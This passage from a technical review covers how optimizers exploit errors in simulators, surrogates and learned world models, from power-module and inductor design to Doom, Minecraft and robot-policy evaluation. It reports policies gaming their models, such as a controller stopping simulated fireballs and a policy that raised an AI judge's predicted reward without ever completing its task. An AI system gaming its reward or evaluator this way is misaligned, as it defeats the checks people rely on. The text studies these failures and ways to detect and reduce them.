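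Jakobi proposed basing the amount of variation on what the engineer already knows about the simulator's inaccuracy. In practice, engineers often adjust the ranges after watching policies fail on the real robot. This is sensible, but it makes the robot part of the optimization, so the optimizer's curse applies to the test results. Suppose an engineer tries five sets of ranges, each of which produces a policy with a true success rate of 70 per cent, and tests each policy 20 times. The highest of the five measured success rates will average a little over 80 per cent. The engineer can get an unbiased figure by retesting the chosen policy, preferably on a second robot and with floors or objects not used in the tuning.

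## Cheap simulators and learned surrogates in engineering design

A simulator can be accurate enough for an optimizer and still be too slow. In *Simplified Swarm Optimization for Surrogate-Assisted Reliability Design*, Yeh (2026) optimized the layers of a power module, a block of chips, copper and ceramic that switches the current in an electric car. Simulating the manufacture of one module took 2.9 hours on average. Each optimization run needed 20,000 evaluations, which would have taken more than six years if simulated one at a time. Yeh instead simulated 60 designs, fitted surrogates to 48 of them and had the optimizers evaluate designs with the surrogates, which take milliseconds per prediction.

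Yeh's surrogates predict a quantity such as stress for a design x as

ŷ(x) = b + Σ aᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²),

where the sum runs over the simulated designs xᵢ. Each simulated design adds a smooth bump or dip centred on itself. Fitting sets the constant b and the heights aᵢ so that the predictions come close to the simulated values without varying more than necessary. The number γ controls the width of the bumps. Close to a simulated design, the prediction follows the data. Between designs it depends on the chosen width, and far from all of them it returns to b, whatever the physics does there.

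### What a held-out test measures

Engineers usually test a surrogate on simulated designs that were not used to fit it. A common measure is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones. R² reflects average error, so it depends on which designs are in the test, whereas the 2ε bound on regret uses the largest error. Yeh kept 12 designs for testing. If a surrogate were badly wrong in a region containing 5 per cent of the designs, all 12 randomly chosen test designs would fall outside that region 54 per cent of the time.

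Flynn measured how much a learned correction's accuracy depends on the designs used to test it. In the gene-circuit problem, the correction predicted the difference between a simpler simulator's score and a more detailed one's. On randomly held-out designs, its R² was between 0.52 and 0.97, depending on the gate library. Flynn then fitted the correction only to designs below the 90th percentile of the simpler simulator's score and tested it on those above. R² ranged from −1.33 to 0.70, and in one library the corrected scores had 34 per cent more error than the uncorrected ones. On designs that optimizers had returned, the median R² was 0.21, though each test contained only 4 to 31 designs.

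The drop was smaller for the burden a circuit puts on its host's growth, where the median R² on returned designs was 0.74. Two features directly available to the model explained most of that difference. A surrogate can therefore remain accurate at the optimum, but testing it on randomly chosen designs can't show this. Holding the highest-scoring designs out of training and testing on them is a better check and needs no extra simulations.

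### The optimization illusion

Song, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HFORD*, give this failure a name and a formal definition. They design inductors and transformers for chips that work at tens of gigahertz. Let f(x) be the response that an electromagnetic solver calculates for layout x, f̂(x) the surrogate's prediction, ȳ the response the engineer wants, and J the mismatch between two responses. The optimizer returns the layout x̂ that minimizes J(f̂(x), ȳ). An optimization illusion occurs when

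J(f̂(x̂), ȳ) ≈ 0 but J(f(x̂), ȳ) ≫ 0,

even though f̂ is accurate on held-out layouts. This is an exploit, with the solver standing in for reality. Song and colleagues expect it when the search leaves the region covered by the training data, especially near the limits of achievable performance. Their surrogate generates whole frequency curves, so it can also produce a smooth, plausible curve that no physical layout would give.

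To reduce the risk, they choose half of the training layouts because their predicted responses are far from any already simulated, which extends the data towards those limits. They also check each finished layout in the solver and restart or adjust the search if the layout fails.

For one inductor, the reported inductance is 0.29 nanohenries against a target of 0.30, and the reported quality factor (higher means less energy lost) is 27.5. Three other methods reached quality factors between 24.9 and 27.7. The new method took about two minutes, while the others took between 49 minutes and 29 hours, but the two minutes exclude the time spent simulating the 5,000 inductors in its training data. The new method's transformer design also matched the other methods' performance, and the predicted curves for both designs agreed well with the solver's.

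Song and colleagues go further and claim to have eliminated the illusion. Two successful examples can't establish that, and the paper doesn't report how often the search failed without the safeguards. The designs were also checked only in simulation, so the results don't show how fabricated devices would perform.

Networks that predict a layout directly from a desired response can also fail when several layouts give that response. For example, if layouts with one turn and three turns both work, a network trained to minimize squared error may propose two turns, which gives a different response. When Song and colleagues re-simulated the proposed layouts, the error was 12.9 per cent for an ordinary network of this kind and 2.7 per cent for one that assigned probabilities to several possible layouts.

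### Designs chosen for low predicted stress

Yeh wanted a module with little warping, little stress in its ceramic and little permanent strain in its solder. The optimizers could vary the ceramic material and the thicknesses of the ceramic and the two copper layers. Yeh then ran the full simulation on the resulting designs with the lowest predicted value of each quantity and on the best compromise among the three, called the knee.

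Warpage predictions were off by only 0.5 per cent on average, but stress predictions were much worse. The table shows the stress errors for designs from the two better optimizers. Negative values mean the surrogate predicted too little stress. After the first search, Yeh added the re-simulated designs to the training data, refitted the surrogates and searched again, a procedure called infill. In the last search, Yeh tested only the lowest-stress designs.

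| Reason for choosing the design | First search | After one round of infill | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest warpage | −0.3% and −1.3% | – | – |
| Knee | −13.4% and −16.5% | +2.5% and −1.2% | – |
| Lowest stress | −26.0% and −26.3% | −10.4% and −10.3% | −9.6% and −9.8% |

In the first search, the surrogate predicted a stress of about 9.6 megapascals for the lowest-stress designs, but the full simulation gave about 13. The original database already contained a design with a simulated stress of 10.55, so an engineer who wanted only low stress would have done better to use that design and skip the search.

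The stress surrogate's R² was only about 0.31 on the held-out test, which was some warning. But the solder-strain surrogate had an R² of about 0.83, and its predictions for the lowest-strain designs were still wrong by up to 33 per cent.

The stress errors seem to depend more on how a design was chosen than on where it lay in the design space. They were largest for designs chosen only for low stress and smallest for designs chosen for something else. Yeh attributes the errors to the edges of the design space, where the database was sparsest. In the first search, 82 per cent of one optimizer's final designs and 69 per cent of the other's had a thickness within 1 per cent of its limit. But at least 53 of the 60 designs in the database also had a thickness exactly at a limit, because Yeh built the database from fixed levels that included the limits. One of the lowest-warpage designs had all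 three thicknesses at their limits, and its stress prediction was wrong by only 0.3 per cent.

Infill removed most of the error at the knees but left an error of about 10 per cent at the lowest-stress designs. Some of this remaining error may come from the simulator's mesh rather than the surrogate. On a finer mesh, the simulated stress in four designs changed by between −16 and +15 per cent, partly because the mesh determined which points were included in the average.

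Neither round found a design with less stress than the best one in the database. Infill at the predicted optimum corrects the surrogate where it underestimates stress, but misses good designs whose stress it overestimates. One test design had a simulated stress of 10.8 megapascals, among the lowest in the database, but the surrogate's prediction was 11.8 megapascals too high. An optimizer that minimizes predicted stress would never choose that design. Engineers therefore need to run some new simulations in sparsely sampled regions as well as at the predicted optimum.

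All these errors are differences between the surrogate and the full simulation. The full simulation underestimated the final warpage of a real module by 15 per cent, and Yeh, the study's author, built none of the optimized modules.

### Regret when every design can be scored

Flynn's problem was small enough to measure regret exactly. Biologists can build logic circuits from genes, choosing each gate from a library of measured ones. The cheap simulator predicts how far apart a circuit's average "on" and "off" outputs will be. Flynn compared its choices with scores from more detailed simulators, which cover variation between individual cells, growth burden and speed of response. The study covered 21,362 designs from five libraries and made 72 comparisons, each for one library, one type and size of circuit, and one detailed score. The regret in each was

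(best score − score of the cheap simulator's choice) / (best score − worst score),

with all scores taken from the detailed simulator. Zero means the cheap simulator chose the best design, and one means it chose the worst.

The mean regret was 0.369. It was at least 0.5 in 25 comparisons and zero in only six. The cheap simulator's choice typically ranked at the 93rd percentile for a score based on variation between cells, but at the 55th for growth burden, barely better than a random pick. The cheap simulator does not represent growth, so the high regret for growth burden comes mainly from leaving out one of the designer's goals rather than from predicting it badly.

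A matched control tested whether more searching would increase regret by itself. Language models proposed circuits, and Flynn selected among them by the cheap simulator's score, then evaluated those selections against two detailed scores. As the search continued, regret in growth burden rose from 0.558 to 0.674, but regret in output separation fell from 0.313 to 0.199 because the cheap simulator's top design was also the best by that measure. So more search did not increase regret by itself. Flynn also says the control isolates the effect of a less faithful model of the same objective, but growth burden is a different objective, so the control can't separate the effect of lower fidelity from the effect of changing the objective.

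The simplest remedy, which worked best, was to re-score the fast simulator's top designs with the detailed one and take the new winner. Flynn spent 34 per cent of the computing budget on re-scoring. Average regret was 0.016 above the best achievable at the same budget, compared with 0.305 for the fast simulator alone and 0.034 for the detailed simulator alone. Re-scoring beat the fast simulator alone in 330 of 360 cases.

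Re-scoring can work even when the fast simulator's ranking is useless, because the final choice is based on the detailed simulator's scores. The best of 30 randomly picked designs ranks, on average, at about the 97th percentile. That was often good enough here, since each circuit had between 15 and 4,845 possible designs. In a photonic block with 2^1,000,000 possible designs, even the 99.99th percentile could be very far from the best, so re-scoring depends on the fast simulator ranking some good designs near the top.

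Flynn, also a sole author, chose the 34 per cent using the same cases that produced these results, so it may work less well on new libraries. The detailed scores combine measurements of single gates, and nobody measured the complete circuits in living cells. Flynn also scored each set of gates in only one order. Checking every order for two circuits still gave regret in all eight comparisons, but the regret changed by 0.27 on average, and the worst fell from 0.999 to 0.123.

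### A learned simulator whose designs held up

Earlier work had shown that optimizing through a learned model can succeed. In *Physical Design using Differentiable Learned Simulators*, Allen, Lopez-Guevara and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to imitate conventional simulators of water and air, used the networks' gradients to improve designs, and then tested the finished designs in the original simulators.

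In one set of tasks, the optimizer shaped two-dimensional tools to catch or direct water. The network's training data showed water hitting only one to four straight segments, but the new designs had either curved tools with many joints or a larger number of obstacles. The designs still scored 3.9 to 37.5 per cent better than those from a sampling method that used the original simulator directly. Allen and colleagues suggest that this worked because the network learned local rules for collisions, which also apply to unfamiliar shapes.

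They also minimized the drag of an airfoil with ten adjustable points. The design from a specialized adjoint solver had a drag coefficient of 0.01902, and those from the learned simulator ranged from 0.01898 to 0.01919. This was an easier test of whether the model could be trusted, because its training data came from random changes to the same ten points.

The water tasks show that a better search can improve a design more than the model's errors worsen it. Longer predictions weakened this advantage, and design quality began to fall after about 225 time steps. The tasks do not measure regret, since the original simulator had no gradients and nobody knew the best possible design.

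The learned simulator also avoided a fault in the original simulator, which sometimes trapped water particles between the joints of a complicated tool. The network did not learn this fault because it was absent from the simpler training scenes. A surrogate can thus remove an exploit as well as create one, although Allen and colleagues did not build and test the tools physically, so they did not check which simulator was right.

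### Trust regions and conservative models

Engineers can also keep the optimizer near designs they have already simulated. A trust-region method searches the surrogate only within a set distance of the current design, simulates the result and calculates

ρ = simulated improvement / predicted improvement.

In a typical version, the engineer shrinks the region if ρ is below a quarter and enlarges it if ρ is above three quarters. For the two wings in the earlier example, ρ was 0.37. The method accepts a new design only if the simulation confirms an improvement. If Yeh had minimized stress alone, starting from the design with a stress of 10.55 megapascals, this rule would have rejected the design with 13 megapascals.

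However, the search may stop at a local optimum and miss a better design further away. Song and colleagues use a softer version when they fit a component into a complete circuit. They add λ‖x − x₀‖² to the quantity they minimize, where x₀ is the starting layout, so a larger change must bring a larger benefit.

Conservative objective models, which Trabucco and colleagues introduced in 2021, change the surrogate itself. For a score that the engineer wants to maximize, training minimizes

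squared error on the data + α × (average prediction for designs an optimizer finds − average prediction for the data).

The second term lowers predictions for designs that an optimizer would favor but that no data support. Its effect is similar to that of the pessimistic score g(x) − u(x), but it doesn't need a separate error estimate. Like that score, it also penalizes good designs that are unlike the existing data. A good value of α is hard to choose without running more simulations. Flynn cites this method as a motivation but tested other pessimistic scores, so Flynn's results are only indirect evidence about this method.

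### Ensembles and risk-averse scores

An ensemble is a set of surrogates or simulators that differ slightly. Allen and colleagues trained up to five networks on different parts of the data and averaged their gradients. Using five networks instead of one reduced the airfoil's drag from 0.01919 to 0.01898. Averaging helps when the networks make different errors, because an optimizer then gains less from any one network's mistake.

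A more cautious approach lowers a design's score when the ensemble's members disagree. Flynn made eight copies of the cheap gene-circuit simulator with slightly different parameters and scored each design by the average of its worst 5 per cent of predictions, which with eight copies is effectively the lowest prediction. The table shows the share of the avoidable regret that each method recovered with the same computing budget. A value of zero means the method's design was as good as the cheap simulator's top design, one means it was as good as the best design, and a negative value means it was worse than the simulator's top design.

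| Score used in the search | Yeast, growth burden | Yeast, cell variation | *E. coli*, growth burden | *E. coli*, cell variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cheap score | 0.007 | −0.720 | −0.724 | 0.155 |
| Average of eight copies | 0.065 | −1.011 | −1.925 | 0.149 |
| Risk-averse score | 0.152 | −3.499 | −1.978 | 0.063 |
| Detailed simulator only | 0.944 | −2.168 | 0.555 | 0.433 |

The risk-averse score did worse than the simpler simulator's ordinary score in three of the four cases. For growth burden in *E. coli*, nearly all of the loss came from replacing the original simulator with the average of the copies. For cell variation in yeast, most of the loss came from the added risk aversion. The detailed simulator also did badly there, because each of its evaluations used as much of the budget as 67 evaluations of the simpler one, so the budget allowed only about 32.

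Caution based on an ensemble's disagreement helps only if its members disagree more about the designs that the fast simulator overrates. In Flynn's tests, the typical correlation between disagreement and the real shortfall was only 0.09. The copies had different parameters but the same equations, so they could all agree on a design even though none of them modeled its burden on growth. Randomizing the friction in a robot simulator has the same weakness when the contact rule is wrong. Flynn suggests that an ensemble with different equations might do better. Engineers would still have to check some designs in a more accurate simulator to find out whether the ensemble's members disagree more where their predictions are wrong.

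## Policies trained or tested inside learned world models

The surrogates in the previous section predict a score for a whole design, whereas a world model takes a situation and an action and predicts the next situation. A series of these predictions makes up a simulated trial. Developers fit the model to recorded experience instead of writing down the physics, so they can use it for things that physics simulators handle badly, such as cloth and liquids.

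Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, built a learned world model of a scenario in the video game Doom where monsters throw fireballs at the player. They first recorded 10,000 rounds played with random moves. One neural network learned to compress each image into 64 numbers. A second learned to predict the next 64 numbers, and whether the player would die, from the current numbers, the chosen move and a memory of earlier images. An evolutionary method then trained a small controller entirely inside this model, scoring it on how long it survived. Finally, they ran the controller in the actual game.

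Developers also use world models for planning, which means searching for a sequence of actions that the model predicts will reach a goal. They also run finished policies in the model to estimate how well those policies would do in reality. Training and planning both optimize against the model, so they can exploit its errors. Evaluating a fixed policy is safer because the policy doesn't change in response to the model's score.

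### How much a small error can matter

The simulation lemma limits the error in a policy's value when that value is estimated with a world model. The value is the policy's expected total reward, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t. The discount factor γ is slightly less than 1, so later rewards count for less. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, the value can be at most 1/(1 − γ) = 100.

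The lemma requires a limit on the uniform error. For every state and action, the model's predicted reward must be within ε_R of the true one. Its probabilities for the next state must also differ from the true ones by at most ε_T, adding up the absolute differences. For any policy, the model's error in value is then at most

ε_R / (1 − γ) + γε_T / (2(1 − γ)²).

Suppose the model predicts rewards perfectly and ε_T is 0.01. For instance, it might give two equally likely outcomes probabilities of 0.505 and 0.495. In each step it puts at most 0.005 of the probability in the wrong place, and a misplaced outcome can change later rewards by up to 0.99 × 100 = 99. Adding this up over all the steps, with discounting, multiplies it by 100 again, so the lemma allows an error of

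0.005 × 99 × 100 = 49.5,

or about half the maximum value.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that the error can't actually get this large, because the usual proof lets the model misplace the same probability more than once. Their own limit is

1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2)),

which is about 33.1 in this example, and a simple case reaches it. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 per step until it breaks down, and has a 0.5 per cent chance of breaking down at each step. If the model predicts that it never will, the policy's value is 100 in the model and 66.9 in reality. By the same argument as the 2ε bound, the best policy in the model can fall short of the truly best one by at most twice the error in value.

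### Why recorded data miss the errors that policies find

Developers usually test a world model on held-out recordings, which measures its average error over the recorded situations. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) proves a version of the lemma that instead averages over the situations the policy reaches inside the model.

The two averages can be very different. Suppose the model's predictions are completely wrong (an error of 1) in one kind of situation, which makes up one in 10,000 recorded steps, and exact everywhere else. Its average error on the recordings is 0.0001. But if the model predicts high rewards in those situations, training will favour actions that lead to them. If the policy ends up spending half its simulated time there, the model's average error over that simulated time is 0.5, which is 5,000 times as high.

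Recordings also leave out actions that nobody took. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) calls this the action-coverage gap. A model trained on human driving has little data on what happens when a car steers in ways that people avoid, but a new policy may steer in those ways.

Ha and Schmidhuber's controller exploited errors of this kind. In some rounds it moved in a way that kept the simulated monsters from firing at all, or made fireballs vanish as they formed. Neither trick works in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber attribute the errors to situations unlike the recorded ones. They add that the controller could read the model's internal memory, which gave it more ways to manipulate the predictions.

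Raising the temperature, a setting that makes the model's predictions more random, reduced the problem. The table shows how many time steps the controllers survived on average. A round lasted at most 2,100 steps, and a player moving at random survived 210 steps in the real game.

| Temperature | Survival in the model | Survival in the game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
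| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, the simulated monsters never fired, whatever the controller did, so it had no reason to learn to dodge. Raising the temperature made the model more random, which brought the fireballs back. It also made it harder for the controller to rely on tricks that needed one exact response, much as domain randomization does for robots. At a temperature of 1.15, the model was harder than the game, and the controller survived longer in the game. But Ha and Schmidhuber found the best temperature by testing controllers in the real game, and doing the same with a robot would take many physical trials.

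### Short simulated trials and pessimism

Errors build up over a simulated trial, so in 2019 Michael Janner and colleagues proposed running trials of only a few steps, each starting from a situation recorded in the real environment. With the error from the earlier example, the model misplaces at most 2.5 per cent of the probability after 5 steps, but up to 63 per cent after 200. The policy still has to take later rewards into account, so a learned estimate of them, which can also be wrong, replaces the rest of the trial.

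Two methods from 2020, MOPO and MOReL, train policies using only a fixed set of recordings. MOPO subtracts a penalty from each predicted reward, and the penalty grows with the model's estimated uncertainty. MOReL ends the simulated trial with a low reward when several models disagree too much about what happens next. Both apply the idea of the pessimistic score g(x) − u(x) at each step, and they depend just as much on a good estimate of the error.

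### Plans that get worse as the search continues

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured how often planning in a world model ends in an exploit. Their main planner samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the best predicted results, samples new sequences similar to those, and repeats this for 30 rounds. In one task, the planner had to guide an agent through a door in a wall to a goal. They ran the plan from each round in the task's original simulator. The plans from round 11 succeeded on 56 per cent of 148 problems, those from round 30 on 39 per cent, and those from round 60 on 28 per cent. Over the same rounds, the plans' predicted distance to the goal kept falling.

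The tests covered 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. In seven, the final plan failed on 14 to 68 per cent of the problems that some earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on 8 per cent or less. These figures probably overstate the harm, because a problem counts as solved if the plan from any round solved it, even by luck. In the wall task, for example, the loss is 52 per cent by this measure, but only about 30 per cent when the last round is compared with the best single round.

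Tian and colleagues tried to identify the failing plans by how unfamiliar their predicted final states were, but did no better than chance because the search had chosen plans whose predicted outcomes looked ordinary. Keeping the actions within the range of the training data raised the success rate in the wall task to 52 per cent but lowered it in two other tasks.

Checking each plan against its own prediction worked better. A small network takes two consecutive predicted states and estimates the total movement that would connect them. If the planned actions add up to a different movement, the plan receives a penalty. This raised success in the wall task from 39 to 76 per cent. The exploit in that task arose partly because some position labels in the recordings did not match the images. A model retrained on corrected labels reached 82 per cent without the check.

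### Agents trained entirely inside a model

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained an agent called Dreamer 4 to play the video game Minecraft without any practice in the game. Its world model learned from 2,541 hours of recorded human play. The policy first learned to imitate the players, then improved by reinforcement learning inside the model. In 1,000 one-hour tests in the actual game, Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe 29 per cent of the time and found a diamond 0.7 per cent of the time. Experienced players need about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions to find a diamond. The reinforcement learning inside the model improved the policy's results in the actual game, especially on the hardest items.

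Hafner and colleagues also limited the policy's opportunities to exploit the model. They penalized the policy for departing from the behaviour it had learned from the players. Their updates to the policy depended on whether an outcome was better or worse than expected, but not on the size of the difference, so a greatly overrated outcome had no more influence than a slightly overrated one. They also trained the policy on extra recordings of successful play, but left these out when training the model to predict the game, so that the model would not learn to predict success too often.

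Training inside a model has also produced clear exploits. *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026) describes a humanoid robot whose task was to grasp and lift a box. Its policy learned to move the hand into a lifting pose, and the simulated box then jumped into its grasp. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) reports a similar fault in a model of a robot arm, where a grasp that missed a cube still attached the cube to the arm. *HaWMPO* (2026) tries to limit the effect of such errors by estimating how far each simulated trial has departed from reality and using that estimate in training. *Dream to Remember* (2026) avoids optimizing a policy inside one of its world models because that model isn't accurate enough.

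### Ranking robot policies in generated video

Evaluating a fixed policy is less demanding than training one. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) adapted Google DeepMind's video generator Veo 2 to predict what a two-armed robot's four cameras would show as it moved. The policy chooses the robot's next movements from the generated images, and the model then generates the images that follow.

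Choromanski and colleagues used a learned world model to test eight versions of a policy on five tasks, such as putting grapes into a compartment of a box, with 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Each simulated trial lasted eight seconds, and people judged from the video whether the robot had succeeded. Across the whole study, the researchers checked the predictions against more than 1,600 real trials. The model ranked the eight versions accurately but predicted lower success rates than the real robots achieved.

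They then changed the scenes by adding new objects, backgrounds or soft toys as distractions. For the strongest policy, predicted and real success rates across these changes had a correlation of 0.86, though this figure comes from only a handful of conditions. The model correctly predicted that unfamiliar objects would hurt performance the most. It still had difficulty simulating contact, especially with small objects, and in one video an object appeared from nowhere.

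Later studies report closer agreement. *RoboWorld* (2026) found a correlation of 0.989 with a leaderboard of real-world results across eight policies. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) found 0.983 for six policies, each tested in the same 90 sessions. However, its model received the actions each policy had already taken, so the policy never responded to the generated images and errors in them could not mislead it. The correlation also depends heavily on the world model. *BWM* (2026) compared six world models on the same five policies, and their correlations with a physics simulator ranged from 0.483 to 0.986.

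Predicted success rates can correlate strongly with measured ones and still contain large errors. *PrimeSim* (2026) tested eight policies whose success rates in a physics simulator ranged from 29 to 85 per cent. Its own world model's predictions were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points. A second model's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the simulator results but were 12 to 18 points too low for the three best policies.

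Other models make tasks easier than they are in reality. Both models in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) did this, and the baseline model in *DreamTrue* (2026) showed robots completing tasks after failed grasps. Such errors may not change the ranking of fixed policies, but a policy trained in such a model could learn to skip grasping the object.

Developers can correct the bias for a given policy with a few real trials. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) does this by repeating a random sample of the simulated trials on the real robot. Suppose a policy succeeds in 80 per cent of 1,000 simulated trials. If 50 of those trials are repeated, and the policy succeeds in 82 per cent of them in simulation but 70 per cent in reality, the simplest correction subtracts the 12-point gap from 80, giving an estimate of 68 per cent. Further training inside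 the model can change the policy's behaviour, and therefore the bias, so developers would need to repeat the real trials.

The policies in the Veo study had learned from people operating real robots, so their training had not steered them towards the video model's errors. Picking the best of eight such policies leaves those errors few chances to affect the choice, whereas training a policy inside the model compares a vast number of slightly different policies.

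Optimization can also exploit the judge that decides whether a trial succeeded. *RoboWorld* and *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* used AI models to judge success from the generated videos. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) trained a policy using only the verdicts of such a judge. The predicted reward rose during training, but the policy never completed the task.

Exploits do less harm when developers use a world model to look for a policy's failures. Choromanski and colleagues looked for scenes in which their strongest policy behaved dangerously. In one, a robot told to grab a red block touched a person's hand, and in another it closed a laptop on a pair of scissors. They reproduced both behaviours with real props. Some failures found this way may come from errors in the model, but these would only be false alarms, which a real test can expose.

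### What could replace verification and validation

A world model learned from video has no equations that a developer could solve on a finer grid, so the usual verification methods don't apply. Validation is harder too, because the model generates futures that nobody has recorded.

Oefinger and colleagues propose a substitute based on how safety engineers approve simulators. Their scale has five levels, and a model has to pass each one before moving to the next:

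- The generated video looks realistic and stays stable over time.
- Different actions lead to correspondingly different results.
- The developer declares the situations and trial lengths for which the model is valid, and the model detects and refuses anything else.
- The developer can tell failures caused by the model from failures caused by the policy.
- Success in the model predicts success in reality, within the declared limits.

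A model's results would count as evidence that a policy is safe only at the last level. Oefinger and colleagues tested two driving models, Vista and Epona, on the lower levels. The model with more realistic video followed the commanded actions less closely, which supports treating realism and response to actions separately.

Refusing unfamiliar inputs may be the hardest requirement to meet. Oefinger and colleagues acknowledge that no detector yet identifies such inputs reliably across different kinds of robot. Tian and colleagues found failing plans whose predicted states looked familiar, so a detector that works on ordinary inputs may still fail on those an optimizer has chosen.

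A correlation measured on fixed policies is also weak evidence of how a policy optimized inside the model will perform in reality. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) therefore proposes separate tests for evaluating policies and for optimizing them. Developers first compare fixed policies in the model and in reality. They then run an optimizer inside the model with a fixed budget and test the policy it returns in reality or in a trusted simulator. If they have a strong reference policy, they can also estimate the returned policy's regret.

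*World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) notes that the same world model can be used to train a policy and to check it. But a policy that exploited an error in the model during training would probably pass the check by exploiting it again. A real trial, or a model with different errors, would be a better test.

### Larger models and fresh data

Exploits may become rare as models grow and train on recordings that cover more situations. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview since revised to cover Dreamer 4, credits that agent's success to a more powerful model and a large, varied set of recordings. When a person tried 16 tasks inside Dreamer 4's world model, such as building a wall or riding a boat, 14 worked, compared with 5 in the best earlier model. The six combinations in which Tian and colleagues found few lost problems also show that a long search doesn't always end in an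 exploit.

Running an exploiting policy in reality produces recordings of the situations where the model was wrong, and retraining the model on them can correct those errors. Ha and Schmidhuber proposed repeating this cycle for difficult tasks. The humanoid's developers retrained their model on data from the policy that made the box jump, and the model no longer made that mistake. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, two rounds of retraining raised success in the hardest setting from 66.6 to 84.8 per cent.

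After each round, the recordings include the latest policy's behavior, so the average error measured on them is closer to the error in the simulation lemma. However, retraining may lead the policy to new errors in the world model. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* leaves open when exploitation will recur.

Developers can also search for errors deliberately. *PROWL* (2026) trains an adversary to find situations that a world model predicts badly, so that the model can learn from them. This worked only when the adversary had to stay fairly close to a reference policy. With a weaker constraint, the adversary swung the camera rapidly, which caused large prediction errors but did not help the model learn useful behaviour.

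Developers can safely collect fresh data by letting a humanoid miss a box, but not by letting a car try a manoeuvre that works only in its world model. They may therefore have to keep a driving policy close to recorded behaviour, even if that rules out some better policies.
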